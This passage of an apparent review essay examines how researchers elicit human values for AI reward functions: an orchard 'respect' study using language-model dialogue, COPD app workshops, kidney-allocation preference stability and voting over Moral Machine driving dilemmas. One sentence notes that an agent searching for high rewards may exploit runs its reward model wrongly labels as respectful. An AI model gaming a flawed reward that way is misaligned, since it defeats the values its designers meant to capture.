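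The researchers measured the overlap between two people as the number of features both used divided by the number at least one used. The average over all pairs was 0.357. They measured agreement on the labels with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.336, though the discussion in the 2024 version gives 0.23. If half of all labels had been "respectful", a kappa of 0.336 would mean that two people agreed on about 67% of the runs, against 50% by chance.

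Some of the 12 features don't look much like respect, such as whether the agent moves efficiently, finishes its task, or eats its own apples. Participants who relied on these features may have been judging whether the agent behaved well in general. If a designer combined these participants' reward models with a separate term for efficiency, efficiency would count twice in the total reward.

Other features depend on the order of events. Some people thought it respectful to clear the rubbish before picking apples. A standard reward function scores one step at a time, so it would miss this order unless the designer added a record of past events to the state. Blair and colleagues' reward model avoids the problem because it takes the whole run as input.

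### Predicting people's labels

Blair and colleagues then tested how well each person's reward model predicted 20 of that person's 50 labels. They compared it with a simpler model that received the person's comments on the sample runs but not the reflective dialogue. They also trained small neural networks on the other 30 labels, one for each person and a collective one on everyone's labels combined.

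A second study, with nine people from the same university, used driving dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment. A self-driving car with failed brakes must either stay on course or swerve, and each choice harms different people or animals. The participants discussed what the car should do, then chose an outcome in 50 dilemmas. They agreed with each other more than the orchard participants did, with a kappa of 0.460. Eight of the nine considered the number of casualties, and eight considered whether pedestrians were obeying traffic rules.

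| Method | Examples per person (orchard / driving) | Orchard | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 4 / 6 | 68% | 65% |
| Comments without the dialogue | 4 / 6 | 59% | 53% |
| Network for each person | 30 / 30 | 59% | 79% |
| Collective network | 30 / 30 | 48% | 77% |

The driving figures are plain accuracy. In the orchard, one label was much more common than the other, so Blair and colleagues averaged the accuracy on respectful runs with the accuracy on disrespectful runs. Random guessing scores about 50% on either measure.

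The dialogue improved on the comments alone by 9 percentage points in the orchard (95% confidence interval 5 to 13) and by 12 points in the driving study (4 to 27). Blair and colleagues credit structured reflection, but the model with the dialogue also had more information from each person, including direct answers about which features mattered. A plain questionnaire about features might have worked about as well. The 2024 version also describes the simpler model as using only comments made before the reflection, which would exclude the comment on the most uncertain run, but the 2025 version describes it as using both kinds of example.

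Blair and colleagues also argue that the collective network did no better than chance in the orchard because people meant different things by respect. These differences probably contributed, but they can't fully explain the result. The labels agreed more often than chance, so a model that predicted the majority's label should have done better than 48%. The collective network had 630 labels to learn from, but everyone had labelled the same runs, so those labels covered at most 50 different runs. It may have failed largely because it had too few runs to learn how to read the grid.

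In the driving study, the dialogue did worse than a network trained on 30 of the same person's labels. That network received each dilemma as a list of 26 numbers, such as the difference in the number of victims, so the researchers had already picked out the relevant features. When the individual networks received pictures instead, their accuracy fell to 67%, close to that of the dialogue. The method therefore looks most useful when nobody knows which features matter and people have time for only a few examples. Blair and colleagues conclude roughly the same.

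They did not train an agent with any of these reward models. They point to earlier work in which trained agents were about as accurate as their reward models, and they expect better language models to improve the results. But a model that is right 68% of the time still mislabels many runs, and an agent that searches for high rewards may find the ones wrongly labeled respectful.

### Three people at a gameboard

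Designers can also work out the meaning of a value with a group. *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values* (2025) describes two workshops that Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues developed for this at TNO, a Dutch research institute. Their test case was Aerial, an app for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease in which symptoms can suddenly get much worse. The app estimates the risk of such a flare-up from a questionnaire and three sensors, and its advice ranges from breathing techniques to contacting a healthcare professional immediately. Referring patients too readily adds to the pressure on clinics, but patients may come to harm if the app refers them too late.

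The researchers first spoke to a general practitioner, a practice assistant, a pharmacist and two patients, and used their dilemmas to write three short scenarios. Three people from the institute discussed the scenarios in a two-hour workshop. They debated, for example, whether the app should recommend more appointments for a smoker with severe symptoms than for a non-smoker who lives healthily. The participants found it hard to name values, so the facilitator restated their remarks as values and checked these with them where possible. The researchers sorted the results into ten values.

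For the second workshop, the researchers selected patient autonomy, patient well-being and pressure on healthcare. They used the research literature to break each one down into "contributors", measurable things that raise or lower it. Pain and stress, for example, lower well-being. The participants were a pharmacist, a paediatric nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who has COPD. They chose the three contributors that mattered most for the app's advice and placed them along an arrow on a gameboard, spacing them to show how much more important one was than another.

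Each contributor had a five-point scale, and participants put coloured poker chips on each point to show which advice was acceptable there: green for care at home without medication, yellow for medication at home, and red for contacting a professional that day. They then considered whether one contributor should change the advice for another. In an earlier pilot, participants decided that moderate pain normally called for medication, but that a patient in moderate pain who wasn't taking prescribed medicine should see a doctor.

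The final three contributors included shortness of breath, which the group had added itself. The researchers had provided a card for pain, but the participants explained that pain is usually less relevant in COPD. Ziegfeld and colleagues list the other two contributors as lifestyle and adherence to therapy, but also write that the group left out lifestyle because it overlapped with adherence. The group agreed that when contributors led to different advice, the app should follow the most cautious. They also refused to let staff shortages affect a patient's care, though they assumed that shortages were uncommon for COPD.

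Because the most cautious advice takes priority, the distances on the arrow don't matter. If severe breathlessness calls for a doctor, the app sends the patient to one, however close together the cards are. This rule will also tend to send more people to doctors, yet none of the final contributors represented the pressure on healthcare. Ziegfeld and colleagues offer these results only as illustrations of the method and leave open how to turn them into quantities for a mathematical model. An app could follow the table that the chips provide, but a designer couldn't use it to work out how many unnecessary appointments are as bad as one missed flare-up, which a reward function would need.

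### Grounding functions and value systems

People can disagree about what a value requires or about how much it matters. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* represents what a value requires with a grounding function, which gives each option one number per value. How much the value matters to a person is reflected in their value system, which is their overall ranking of the options. A formula that combines the numbers can represent this ranking.

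In the paper's example, a traveller chooses between a congested route through the city and a highway. The values are efficiency, measured by time, and sustainability, measured by fuel. Both are costs, so the numbers are negative. The grounding function gives the city route (−1.8, −2.0) and the highway (−2.1, −1.2). Suppose the traveller gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1:

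City: 2(−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6

Highway: 2(−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4

The traveller takes the highway because it saves enough fuel to make up for the delay, even though efficiency matters more to this person and the city route is faster. The traveller would take the city route only if the weight on efficiency were above about 2.67.

As with the weights in Aliman and Kester's scheme, a two-to-one ratio means little until the units are fixed. If someone measures time in units half as large, the efficiency numbers double and the same weights give −9.2 for the city route and −9.6 for the highway, so the city route scores higher.

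The method learns the grounding and the weights separately. It learns the grounding from comparisons of how much better one option serves a single value than another. Rankings alone would not be enough, because a program could rank every route correctly for each value but get the distances between them wrong, and so reach the wrong total. It learns a person's weights by applying inverse reinforcement learning to their choices. So far the people have been simulated. On a map based on Shanghai's roads, the program recovered the grounding almost perfectly. It did less well with simulated firefighters, who had to balance good professional practice against saving lives at all costs.

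*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends this to groups. Its program learns one grounding for a whole society and clusters people who give the values similar weights. Among 15 simulated firefighters, the learned grounding matched the individuals' judgements about each value in at least 95% of comparisons. But the researchers had given all the firefighters the same grounding, so there was already a consensus to find.

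Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues recognise that people may understand a value differently, but they expect near-consensus in many settings. The orchard study gives a reason not to rely on this, since students at one university disagreed considerably about respect in a very simple game. Suppose one participant thinks that entering a neighbour's orchard to clear rubbish is respectful, while everyone else thinks it is an intrusion. A program that assumes they all understand respect the same way could wrongly infer that this participant cares little about it.

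Medicine is their example of a field with an agreed grounding, and the earlier paper lists autonomy among its agreed values. Yet in the COPD workshop, participants' personal shortlists included three different contributors to autonomy: adherence to therapy, the possibility of making decisions, and knowledge of the illness and its treatment. Adherence is an odd measure of autonomy, since a well-informed patient who decides against a drug is exercising autonomy but would score badly on adherence.

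A personal reward model doesn't require people to mean the same thing by a value, but they are harder to compare when they don't. If two people define respect differently, it's unclear what it would mean for one to give it twice as much weight as the other. This is one reason Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues want a common grounding.

Both papers also assume that people add up values with fixed weights, so that a gain in one can compensate for a loss in another. But under the COPD group's rule, if breathlessness is severe enough to call for a doctor, no score on another contributor can change the advice.

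### Whether the dialogue creates the value

Participants in the orchard study labelled the test runs after the dialogue. If the language model's suggestion about rubbish changed someone's idea of respect, the change would appear in both the conversation and the labels, and the program would get credit for predicting a view it had helped to form.

There is some evidence that this happened. In interviews, at least five of the 21 participants said the model's guesses and suggestions had made them reconsider or clarify their definitions, and two of them had thought about respect in new ways. Seven of the 21 chose to comment on the first runs again. Others kept their original view.

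Blair and colleagues draw on the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who argued that in unfamiliar situations people construct specific preferences from vaguer values. They do not claim that people already had a complete definition of respect before the dialogue. Most people have probably never considered how a robot should behave in someone else's orchard, so if Fischhoff is right, a definition that changes during the dialogue may better express what they care about. The researchers also point to the driving study, where people's opinions were more settled and only one of the nine went back over their comments, yet the dialogue still improved the predictions. They conclude that the dialogue helps people communicate views they already hold. This conclusion is reasonable, though it rests on nine people and a wide confidence interval.

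The reply defends reflection in general, but it doesn't show that people would have reached the same definitions with different suggestions. The wording of a suggestion can also matter, since asking whether an agent "steals" apples implies that taking them is wrong. Both suggestions in the researchers' example correspond to features on their list of 12, and the list doesn't show which features participants thought of themselves and which they accepted from the model. To measure the effect of the suggestions, Blair and colleagues could have had people label some runs before the dialogue as well as after it, and given randomly chosen participants different suggestions, but they did neither.

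Human facilitators can also steer people. The TNO researchers chose responsibility as the theme of the scenarios and handed out a list of common healthcare values, and the facilitator raised the question of whether the app should take smoking into account. But workshop participants can hear one another object, which isn't possible for a person alone with a language model. If the same model were used to interview thousands of people and tended to make the same suggestions, it could push them all in the same direction.

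## Kidney allocation: survey answers that change over time

The students in the orchard study labelled each test run once, so nobody knows whether they would have given the same labels a week later. Most surveys of moral values don't test this either, but researchers studying who should receive a donated kidney have given the same people the same choices up to 20 times. If someone's answer keeps changing, it is unclear which answer a designer should build into a reward function.

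This research grew out of a survey that asked each question only once. Some people with kidney failure have a friend or relative who is willing to donate a kidney but isn't a medical match. A kidney exchange arranges swaps among such pairs, so that each donor gives to somebody else's patient. All the operations in a swap happen at the same time so that a donor can't back out once their own patient has a kidney, and exchanges therefore usually cap swaps at two, three or four pairs. Even with this limit, finding the best set of swaps in a large pool is too complex for people, so exchanges use algorithms. Committees often set weights in these algorithms that favour some patients over others. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tried to get such weights from the public in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020).

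### Eight patients and 28 choices

Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people, recruited online, to name four things about a patient that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four it ought not to. Respondents named age 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, although the instructions had used age as an example. Next came health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use (53 against 5), general health (44 against 9) and dependants (18 against 5). The researchers kept the top three. Asking an open question is one way to cover the features people care about, but it measures which features come to mind. Only nine people proposed criminal records, and the researchers note that many more might have approved of considering them if asked directly.

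The researchers then reduced each feature to two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs. Each of 289 new participants chose a patient from every pair, and the researchers fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the 8,092 choices. In their version of the model, the chance that a respondent prefers one patient to another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of both scores.

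| Age | Drinking | Other health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Past cancer | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | Healthy | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Past cancer | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Past cancer | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | Healthy | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Past cancer | 0.003 |

Respondents had compared only single patients, never groups such as two young patients and three old ones, so Freedman and colleagues did not let the scores affect how many people get a kidney. Their program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the solution of that size with the highest total score. Suppose one patient with blood type A has a donor with type B, and two patients with type B each have a donor with type A. Only one of the two type B patients can swap donors with the type A patient, and the scores determine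 which.

The researchers ran 20 simulations, each covering five years of daily matching. Without the scores, every kind of patient had about a 62% chance of a match. With them, the program matched about the same share of patients overall, but it matched those with the highest score nearly twice as often as those with the lowest. Almost all of this change was among pairs in which the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB. Few suitable swaps exist for these pairs, so matching one patient usually leaves another unmatched.

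The sizes of the scores made very little difference. When the researchers kept the order but changed the scores to 1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on, the results were almost the same. In principle, the two sets of scores can lead to different choices. The fitted scores favour treating the top and bottom patients in the table over treating two patients of the second kind, by 1.00 to 0.47, while the evenly spaced scores favour the reverse, by 1.998 to 1.993. Such cases evidently had little effect in the simulations.

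The study therefore largely avoids the problem of weight, because a tie-break needs little more than a ranking. Freedman and colleagues warn that the top score does not make the first patient four times as important as the second. The ratio also depends on how the model is written. If we replace each score with its logarithm, we get the version of Bradley–Terry from the farm example, which fits the answers equally well but has no fourfold ratio.

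### Two readings of one probability

Later kidney studies gave weights to features, so that a model could score patients nobody had seen. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for each child and 0.08 for each year of life the transplant would add. One patient has two children and would gain 5 years. The other has no children and would gain 25 years. Their scores are

First patient: 2(0.6) + 5(0.08) = 1.6

Second patient: 0(0.6) + 25(0.08) = 2.0

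The gap is 0.4, so the model predicts that the respondent will choose the first patient with probability 1 / (1 + e^0.4), or about 40%. Under these weights, one child counts as much as 7.5 years of life.

The 40% could mean that four people in ten always choose the parent and the other six never do, or that every person chooses the parent on four days out of ten. In the first case, people have firm values and disagree with each other, while in the second, nobody has a settled answer. A survey that asks each person once would produce the same totals either way, so researchers have to ask the same people again to distinguish the two cases.

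### The same questions over two weeks

In two studies reported in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked participants to choose which patient should get a kidney. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices were repeated in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The first study described patients by the decades of life they would gain, their children, their drinking and their past crimes. The second used years of life gained, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity, and presented each repeated choice twice a session. Many people dropped out. The results cover the 19 of 30 participants in the first study and the 52 of 82 in the second who answered at least 300 questions.

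Response stability is the percentage of times a person gives their most frequent answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten has a stability of 80%, and the lowest possible value is 50%. Stability was about 99% on choices where nearly everyone agreed. On controversial choices, Boerstler and colleagues report that people departed from their usual answer about 10–18% of the time. For the four cases that truly divided participants, the rate was between 10% and 14%. Only five of the 52 people in the second study answered every repeated choice the same way each time.

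The stability scale makes people look more consistent than they are. Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average, because one side usually comes up more often than the other. A stability of 86% is only about two-thirds of the way from random answers to perfect consistency.

People also change their answers to other moral dilemmas. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong of trolley problems, in which a person can sacrifice some people to save others. Between 8% and 20% of participants changed their minds about whether the person should do it. This range is almost identical to the kidney results, but it measures how many people switched sides, while the kidney results measure how often people departed from their usual answer. If everyone departed from their usual kidney answer 14% of the time, two answers from the same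 person would differ about 24% of the time. A trolley problem is also a choice between acting and doing nothing, whereas a kidney has to go to one patient or the other.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with more people and eight features. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, the analysis covers only the 404 who completed at least three valid sessions. People who keep coming back may well be more careful than those who drop out, so the public's answers as a whole could be less stable. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% depending on the choice, and was lower when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient than when the features were evenly split.

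### Has the person's rule changed?

Six repeated questions say little about how someone decides in general. Both teams therefore fitted a separate model to each session's answers and checked how often a person's models agreed about thousands of other pairs of patients. In the 2025 study, model stability is this agreement after a correction for chance. If two models agree on 85% of pairs, and chance alone would produce 50%, model stability is

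(0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

Two models of the same person can disagree even if the person has not changed, because 60 answers give only a rough idea of someone's rule. To measure this effect, Boerstler and colleagues had a computer answer the participants' questions using a fixed list of rules. In the second study, models of the computer's separate sessions disagreed 11% of the time. Models of real participants' sessions disagreed 20% of the time, so about half of their disagreement could come from fitting the models.

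Models of different people agreed 73% of the time, only slightly less often than models of the same person. The real difference is probably larger than these figures imply, because the researchers built the models of different people from all of each person's sessions. The extra data would have made those models more accurate and raised their agreement.

Among the 404 participants, model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median on each kind of stability.

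| Repeated answers | Session models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Few features at first, and fewer later |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | More features at first, and fewer later |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Many features, with shifting weights |

These labels are relative, since a split at the median makes half of any group "unstable". The shifting weights in the last row should also be interpreted cautiously. The researchers measured the shifts with a running total that can only go up, and random answers would make the fitted weights vary even if the person's values stayed the same.

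The last group was the hardest to predict. Neural networks trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the first, and for a small language model trained on everyone's answers the difference was 5 points. Some of that is unavoidable, because even a perfect model of someone who gives their usual answer 80% of the time will get one answer in five wrong. But that kind of randomness wouldn't make the error rate rise over time. For this group, it rose as participants answered more questions after the training session, in models trained on three of the four sessions tested. That is better evidence than the high error rate alone that something about these people's decisions was changing.

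### Why an answer changes

The best-supported explanation for the changing answers is that some choices are difficult. In the 2024 study, participants changed their answers more often when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores. The larger study found the same relationship, and it is the stronger test because the researchers estimated the weights from the questions they had not repeated. A person who sees two patients as nearly equal may have stable values but be indifferent between them, so small things could tip the choice either way. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients are not indifferent, so instability that is harmless in a survey can matter a great deal in a hospital.

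Carelessness does not explain much of the change in answers. Participants in the second 2024 study had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer to give unusual answers than usual ones, averaging 13.7 and 9.1 seconds in one case. The number of differences between the patients did not explain much either, since one choice with five differences had a stability of 99% and three others with five had about 86–88%.

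Fatigue may still play a part, though it is hard to separate from learning. The people in the top two rows of the table relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired and looked only at what mattered most to them, or they may have started without a clear view and learned over a few hundred choices that most of the features did not matter to them. The choices look the same either way, but a designer should probably prefer the early answers if people were tired and the late ones if they were learning.

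Some people change their minds for reasons. In interviews, one participant first said that a patient's ability to work should not count, but then used it to compare two patients because it seemed to indicate quality of life after the transplant. A designer who treated the second answer as a mistake would discard the more considered view.

The timing of the answers could help separate these explanations. If two answers from one session differ as often as two answers given a week apart, the cause is probably momentary noise. If answers match within a session but differ between sessions, the person's view has more likely changed. The larger study and the second 2024 study both presented each repeated choice twice per session, so their data would allow this comparison. However, their main stability figures pool all presentations.

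### What a sum of weights leaves out

The interviews come from *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of how people reach these decisions. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues asked 20 members of the American public which features should count, then presented them with three pairs of patients and discussed the reasons for each choice. Two of the pairs had produced unstable answers in the 2024 study.

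A linear model, like the one in the invented example, adds a fixed amount for each unit of each feature. Half of the participants treated at least one feature differently. Some considered whether a patient had dependants but not how many, because losing a parent is terrible whether it happens to one child or two. They would reject a weight of 0.6 per child, which gives the second child as much importance as the first. Others ignored time on the waiting list until it approached five years, since the researchers had told them that patients on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average.

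How much a feature counted also depended on other features. Two participants counted children only if they were young. Another gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were otherwise similar. Several ignored small differences, and some considered the features in order. One looked first at the years of life each patient would gain, and considered dependants only if those years were close. A few gave each patient points, much as a linear model does, but when the researchers asked about weights, participants could say only which features mattered more, not by how much.

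Someone who always follows such a rule can still appear inconsistent when a linear model is fitted to their answers. The computer in the 2024 study used this kind of ordered list, yet models fitted to its different sessions gave conflicting predictions for one pair in nine. But the form of the model cannot fully explain why some people's answers appear unstable, because neural networks, which can represent thresholds and interactions, also had trouble with the least stable group. However, the networks had few answers per person to learn from.

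A rule that ignores small differences can also produce preferences that no set of scores will fit. Suppose the participant who put years of life first regards a difference of up to five years as close, and then favours the patient with more dependants. Consider three patients:

- Ana would gain 10 years and has two dependants.
- Ben would gain 15 years and has one dependant.
- Cara would gain 20 years and has none.

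The person chooses Ana over Ben because their years are close and she has more dependants, and Ben over Cara for the same reason. But the person chooses Cara over Ana, because 10 extra years is too much to ignore. These preferences are circular, which breaks one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for a utility function. The person could give these three answers every day for a year and have a response stability of 100%, so repeating the questions would not reveal the circularity.

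A more flexible model may be enough for a designer who only wants accurate predictions. Keswani and colleagues want the model to reason in a way people recognise, and suggest combining personal rules with a points system for cases the rules don't settle. One participant worried that an AI system would not share "my thought process" and might rank priorities differently. Seventeen of the 20 participants urged caution about using AI in these decisions, though 13 thought it could be useful.

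### Letting the program choose the questions

A session of 60 choices took about 22 minutes in the 404-person study, and a designer consulting busy doctors or sick patients would want to ask fewer questions. Active learning aims to reduce the number by using a person's earlier answers to choose the next question. The orchard program did this when it picked the run that was hardest for it to judge.

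A program learns little from a question whose answer it can already predict. With the invented weights, asking whether to prefer a patient with two children and 25 years to gain over one with no children and 5 years would therefore be of little use. A better question compares a patient with two children and 5 years to gain with one who has no children and 20 years. Both score 1.6, so either answer would help the program estimate the exchange rate between children and years.

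But the kidney studies found that answers to such close calls are the least stable. An active learner would therefore collect many unreliable answers and use them to decide what to ask next. If a person changes their mind halfway through, the learner may keep asking questions suited to their old view. And if the learner assumes a linear model, it may never ask the questions that would reveal a threshold.

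*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested these worries with simulated respondents. One program chose the pair closest to its estimated dividing line between the two answers. A second, Bayesian program tracked many possible sets of preferences and chose the question that should best distinguish among them. A third picked questions at random.

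With few features, the Bayesian program recovered well after the simulated person's preferences changed and soon outperformed random questions. With many features and a drastic change, both active methods did about as well as random questions or worse. They also lost their advantage when the simulated person's way of deciding differed greatly from the model. The Bayesian program still worked well when noise made answers more random as the two patients' scores got closer. When noise changed the preferences themselves from one question to the next, active learning helped only if the variation was small.

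These results support using active learning for a narrow decision with a few well-understood features. They can't show how often real moral preferences are that simple, because the researchers chose how their simulated people would behave. A cautious designer could mix questions chosen by the program with random ones, so that some of the data doesn't depend on the program's assumptions.

### Which inconsistencies have a remedy

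Repeating a question and taking the majority answer works well for correcting occasional lapses. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, and each answer is independent of the others, the majority of three answers will match it about 95% of the time. Repetition helps less when the person has only a slight preference. If they choose one patient 60% of the time, the majority of three answers will favor that patient about 65% of the time. Asking more times would eventually reveal the preference, but it is doubtful that such a slight and changeable preference should determine who gets a kidney.

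Averaging over many people, as Freedman and colleagues did, takes less work and can produce a steady ranking even if individuals' answers change. Even the closest neighbours in their ranking differ by about 60% to 40% in the fitted model. That is a wide margin for 289 respondents, so random changes of the size found in the later studies would probably not reverse the order in a second survey. The 2024 study had only 52 participants, and on one of its choices they favoured the first patient by just 53% to 47%. An algorithm that turned that result into a ranking would favour the first kind of patient in every tie, despite the nearly even split.

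Averaging survey answers shows which patient people prefer more reliably than how strongly they prefer that patient. Suppose 80% of people usually favour one patient and 20% the other, and each person gives the opposite of their usual answer 14% of the time. A survey will find a split of about 72% to 28%, because more people can switch away from the majority than towards it. The favoured patient still comes first, which is enough to break a tie. But the gap between the Bradley–Terry scores falls from 1.39 to 0.92, so a reward function built on these answers would underestimate how strongly people usually favour that patient.

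None of these studies tested whether a population's average answers stay the same over time. As with Hibbard's averages, surveying more people would not cancel out a shift that most of them share, such as one caused by the information they were shown. Averaging also cannot help a personal assistant meant to follow one doctor's values, because other people's answers are weak evidence of what that doctor would decide.

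A program can instead keep track of its uncertainty and act on its own only when its prediction is near 0 or 100%. If it predicts a 40% chance that a person would choose the first patient, it can pass the decision to a human or hold a lottery. This works well when the person is indifferent or the choice is close. It doesn't solve the problem of changing values, because the program still needs some assumption about why the answers vary. Some methods give more weight to recent answers, which makes sense if the person is learning, but if the person is getting tired, the program could learn habits caused by fatigue. Other methods treat unusual answers as noise and might discard a real change of mind.

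The researchers recommend handling that problem by asking people for their reasons. "I hadn't thought about quality of life" is a reason to follow someone's new answer, while "I clicked too fast" is a reason to ignore it. Reasons can also reveal thresholds and exceptions that a linear model misses. However, interviews cost far more than surveys, and four of the 20 participants changed an opinion during theirs, as some students did in the orchard dialogue. Stated reasons also don't always match choices. In the 404-person study, people whose choices depended on very few features still tended to rate several others as important.

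People gave almost the same answers every time when one patient had a clear advantage, and changed their answers mostly in close calls. This evidence does not support the general objection that human values are too inconsistent for a machine to follow. Circular preferences like those about Ana, Ben and Cara are a more serious problem, because repeating the questions, averaging the answers or allowing for uncertainty about the weights cannot make the three choices consistent. A program could point out the circle and ask the person to reconsider. If the person stands by all three answers, the designer would have to overrule one of them or stop using a single score for each patient.

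## Self-driving cars: combining the answers of people who disagree

A population can be just as hard to represent with a single score as one person with circular preferences, even if everyone in it is consistent, because people want different things. Designers can sometimes give each person a separate reward model, as in the orchard study, but a self-driving car also endangers pedestrians who never chose it or its settings, so everyone has to live with the same rule. The largest attempt to base such a rule on public answers used the Moral Machine, the online experiment that supplied the driving dilemmas in the orchard researchers' second study.

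### Forty million decisions

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to a website decided whether a car with failed brakes should stay on course or swerve. Either way, it would kill one group of one to five characters and spare another. The 20 possible characters included a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

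Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 covered each of six contrasts twice: gender, age, fitness, social status, humans against pets, and larger against smaller groups. The program also varied who would die if the car did nothing, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. These nine factors produce about 26 million dilemmas, far too many for an ordinary survey, so the researchers built a game that people would share.

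"The Moral Machine experiment" measured each preference as a difference in the probability of being spared, averaged over all the other factors. For age, the difference was 0.49 in favour of the young, so in a dilemma between young and elderly people, about three choices in four spared the young. Visitors also strongly preferred to spare humans over pets and more lives over fewer, and had weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of higher status. As with the kidney choices, the totals do not show whether a quarter of visitors always spared the elderly or most visitors did so occasionally.

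The visitors chose to take part, so they are not representative of their countries. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the sample as arguably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are interested in driverless cars. Almost half a million visitors also gave their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. Splitting them by any one of these never produced two groups with opposite preferences. For example, both men and women tended to spare women, though women did so more. This is useful evidence about the visitors, but many pedestrians have no interest in driverless cars and may have different preferences.

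The researchers then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places under French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger preference for sparing women.

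Most of these differences are in degree, but they can still reverse a decision. Suppose people in two countries give each life 1 point, and add 1.5 points for a child in the first country and 0.5 in the second. If a car has to choose between sparing one child and sparing two elderly people, the child scores higher under the first country's weights (2.5 to 2), but the elderly pair scores higher under the second country's (2 to 1.5).

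### One formula for 1.3 million voters

Several of the same researchers helped build a system that would make such decisions. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18.3 million comparisons by 1.3 million visitors to the site. They argued that a machine doesn't need agreed ethical principles if it combines people's opinions on the dilemmas.

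After collecting the comparisons, they fitted a model to each voter. They described every outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many girls or elderly men it involved and whether they were crossing legally. As in the later kidney studies, an outcome's score is a weighted sum of these numbers, with separate weights for each voter. The probability that the voter chooses outcome x over outcome z is

P(x over z) = Φ(score of x − score of z)

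where Φ turns a gap into a probability using the bell curve. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 1 gives 84%. This is the Thurstone–Mosteller model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry.

Next, the researchers averaged the weights of all the voters, because a car could not run 1.3 million models in the split second it has to act. In a crash, the car would use the averaged model to represent an electorate and simulate its vote on the available outcomes.

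Different voting rules can elect different winners. One rule counts only first choices, while another, the Borda count, gives points for every position in a voter's ranking. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of rule hardly matters in their system. The outcome with the highest average score wins, or at least ties, under any rule that treats all voters alike and all outcomes alike, and never penalises an outcome for gaining support. The car therefore only has to calculate each outcome's average score and choose the outcome with the highest.

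The proof applies to the imaginary electorate described by the averaged weights, which may not vote as the 1.3 million people would. To see how much averaging changed the result, the researchers ran a Borda count on each of 3,000 test dilemmas, using votes sampled from the individual models. The averaged model chose the same winner as this count 98.2% of the time when there were two outcomes and 95.1% when there were ten. These figures suggest that averaging rarely changes the winner, though agreement may well be lower on the dilemmas that divide people most.

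They also do not show that the individual models are right. Each voter had made about 14 comparisons, which is very few for estimating 23 weights. In a simulation with ten features, the models led to the correct winner 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% of the time with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 may be too few. They point to later work that improved the predictions by assuming that all voters' weights come from a common distribution. Each voter's weights are then estimated partly from other people's answers, which also pulls the estimates for unusual voters towards everyone else's.

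### Sixty voters against forty

Suppose 60 voters give some feature a weight of +1 and 40 give it −1. The average is

(60 × 1 + 40 × (−1)) / 100 = +0.2

If two outcomes differ only in that feature, the one that has it scores 0.2 higher and the car chooses it. The 60% of voters in the majority therefore get their preferred outcome in every such crash.

Averaging can differ from majority rule because the size of the weights also matters. If the 40 voters give the feature −2 instead of −1, the average becomes −0.2 and the minority wins every time. In this model, larger weights mean more predictable answers. A voter with a weight of 1 chooses the favoured outcome 84% of the time, and a voter with a weight of 2 does so 98% of the time. If all 100 people actually voted, the majority's outcome would win by about 51% to 49%, but the car would choose the minority's outcome. The theorem about voting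 rules does not rule this out.

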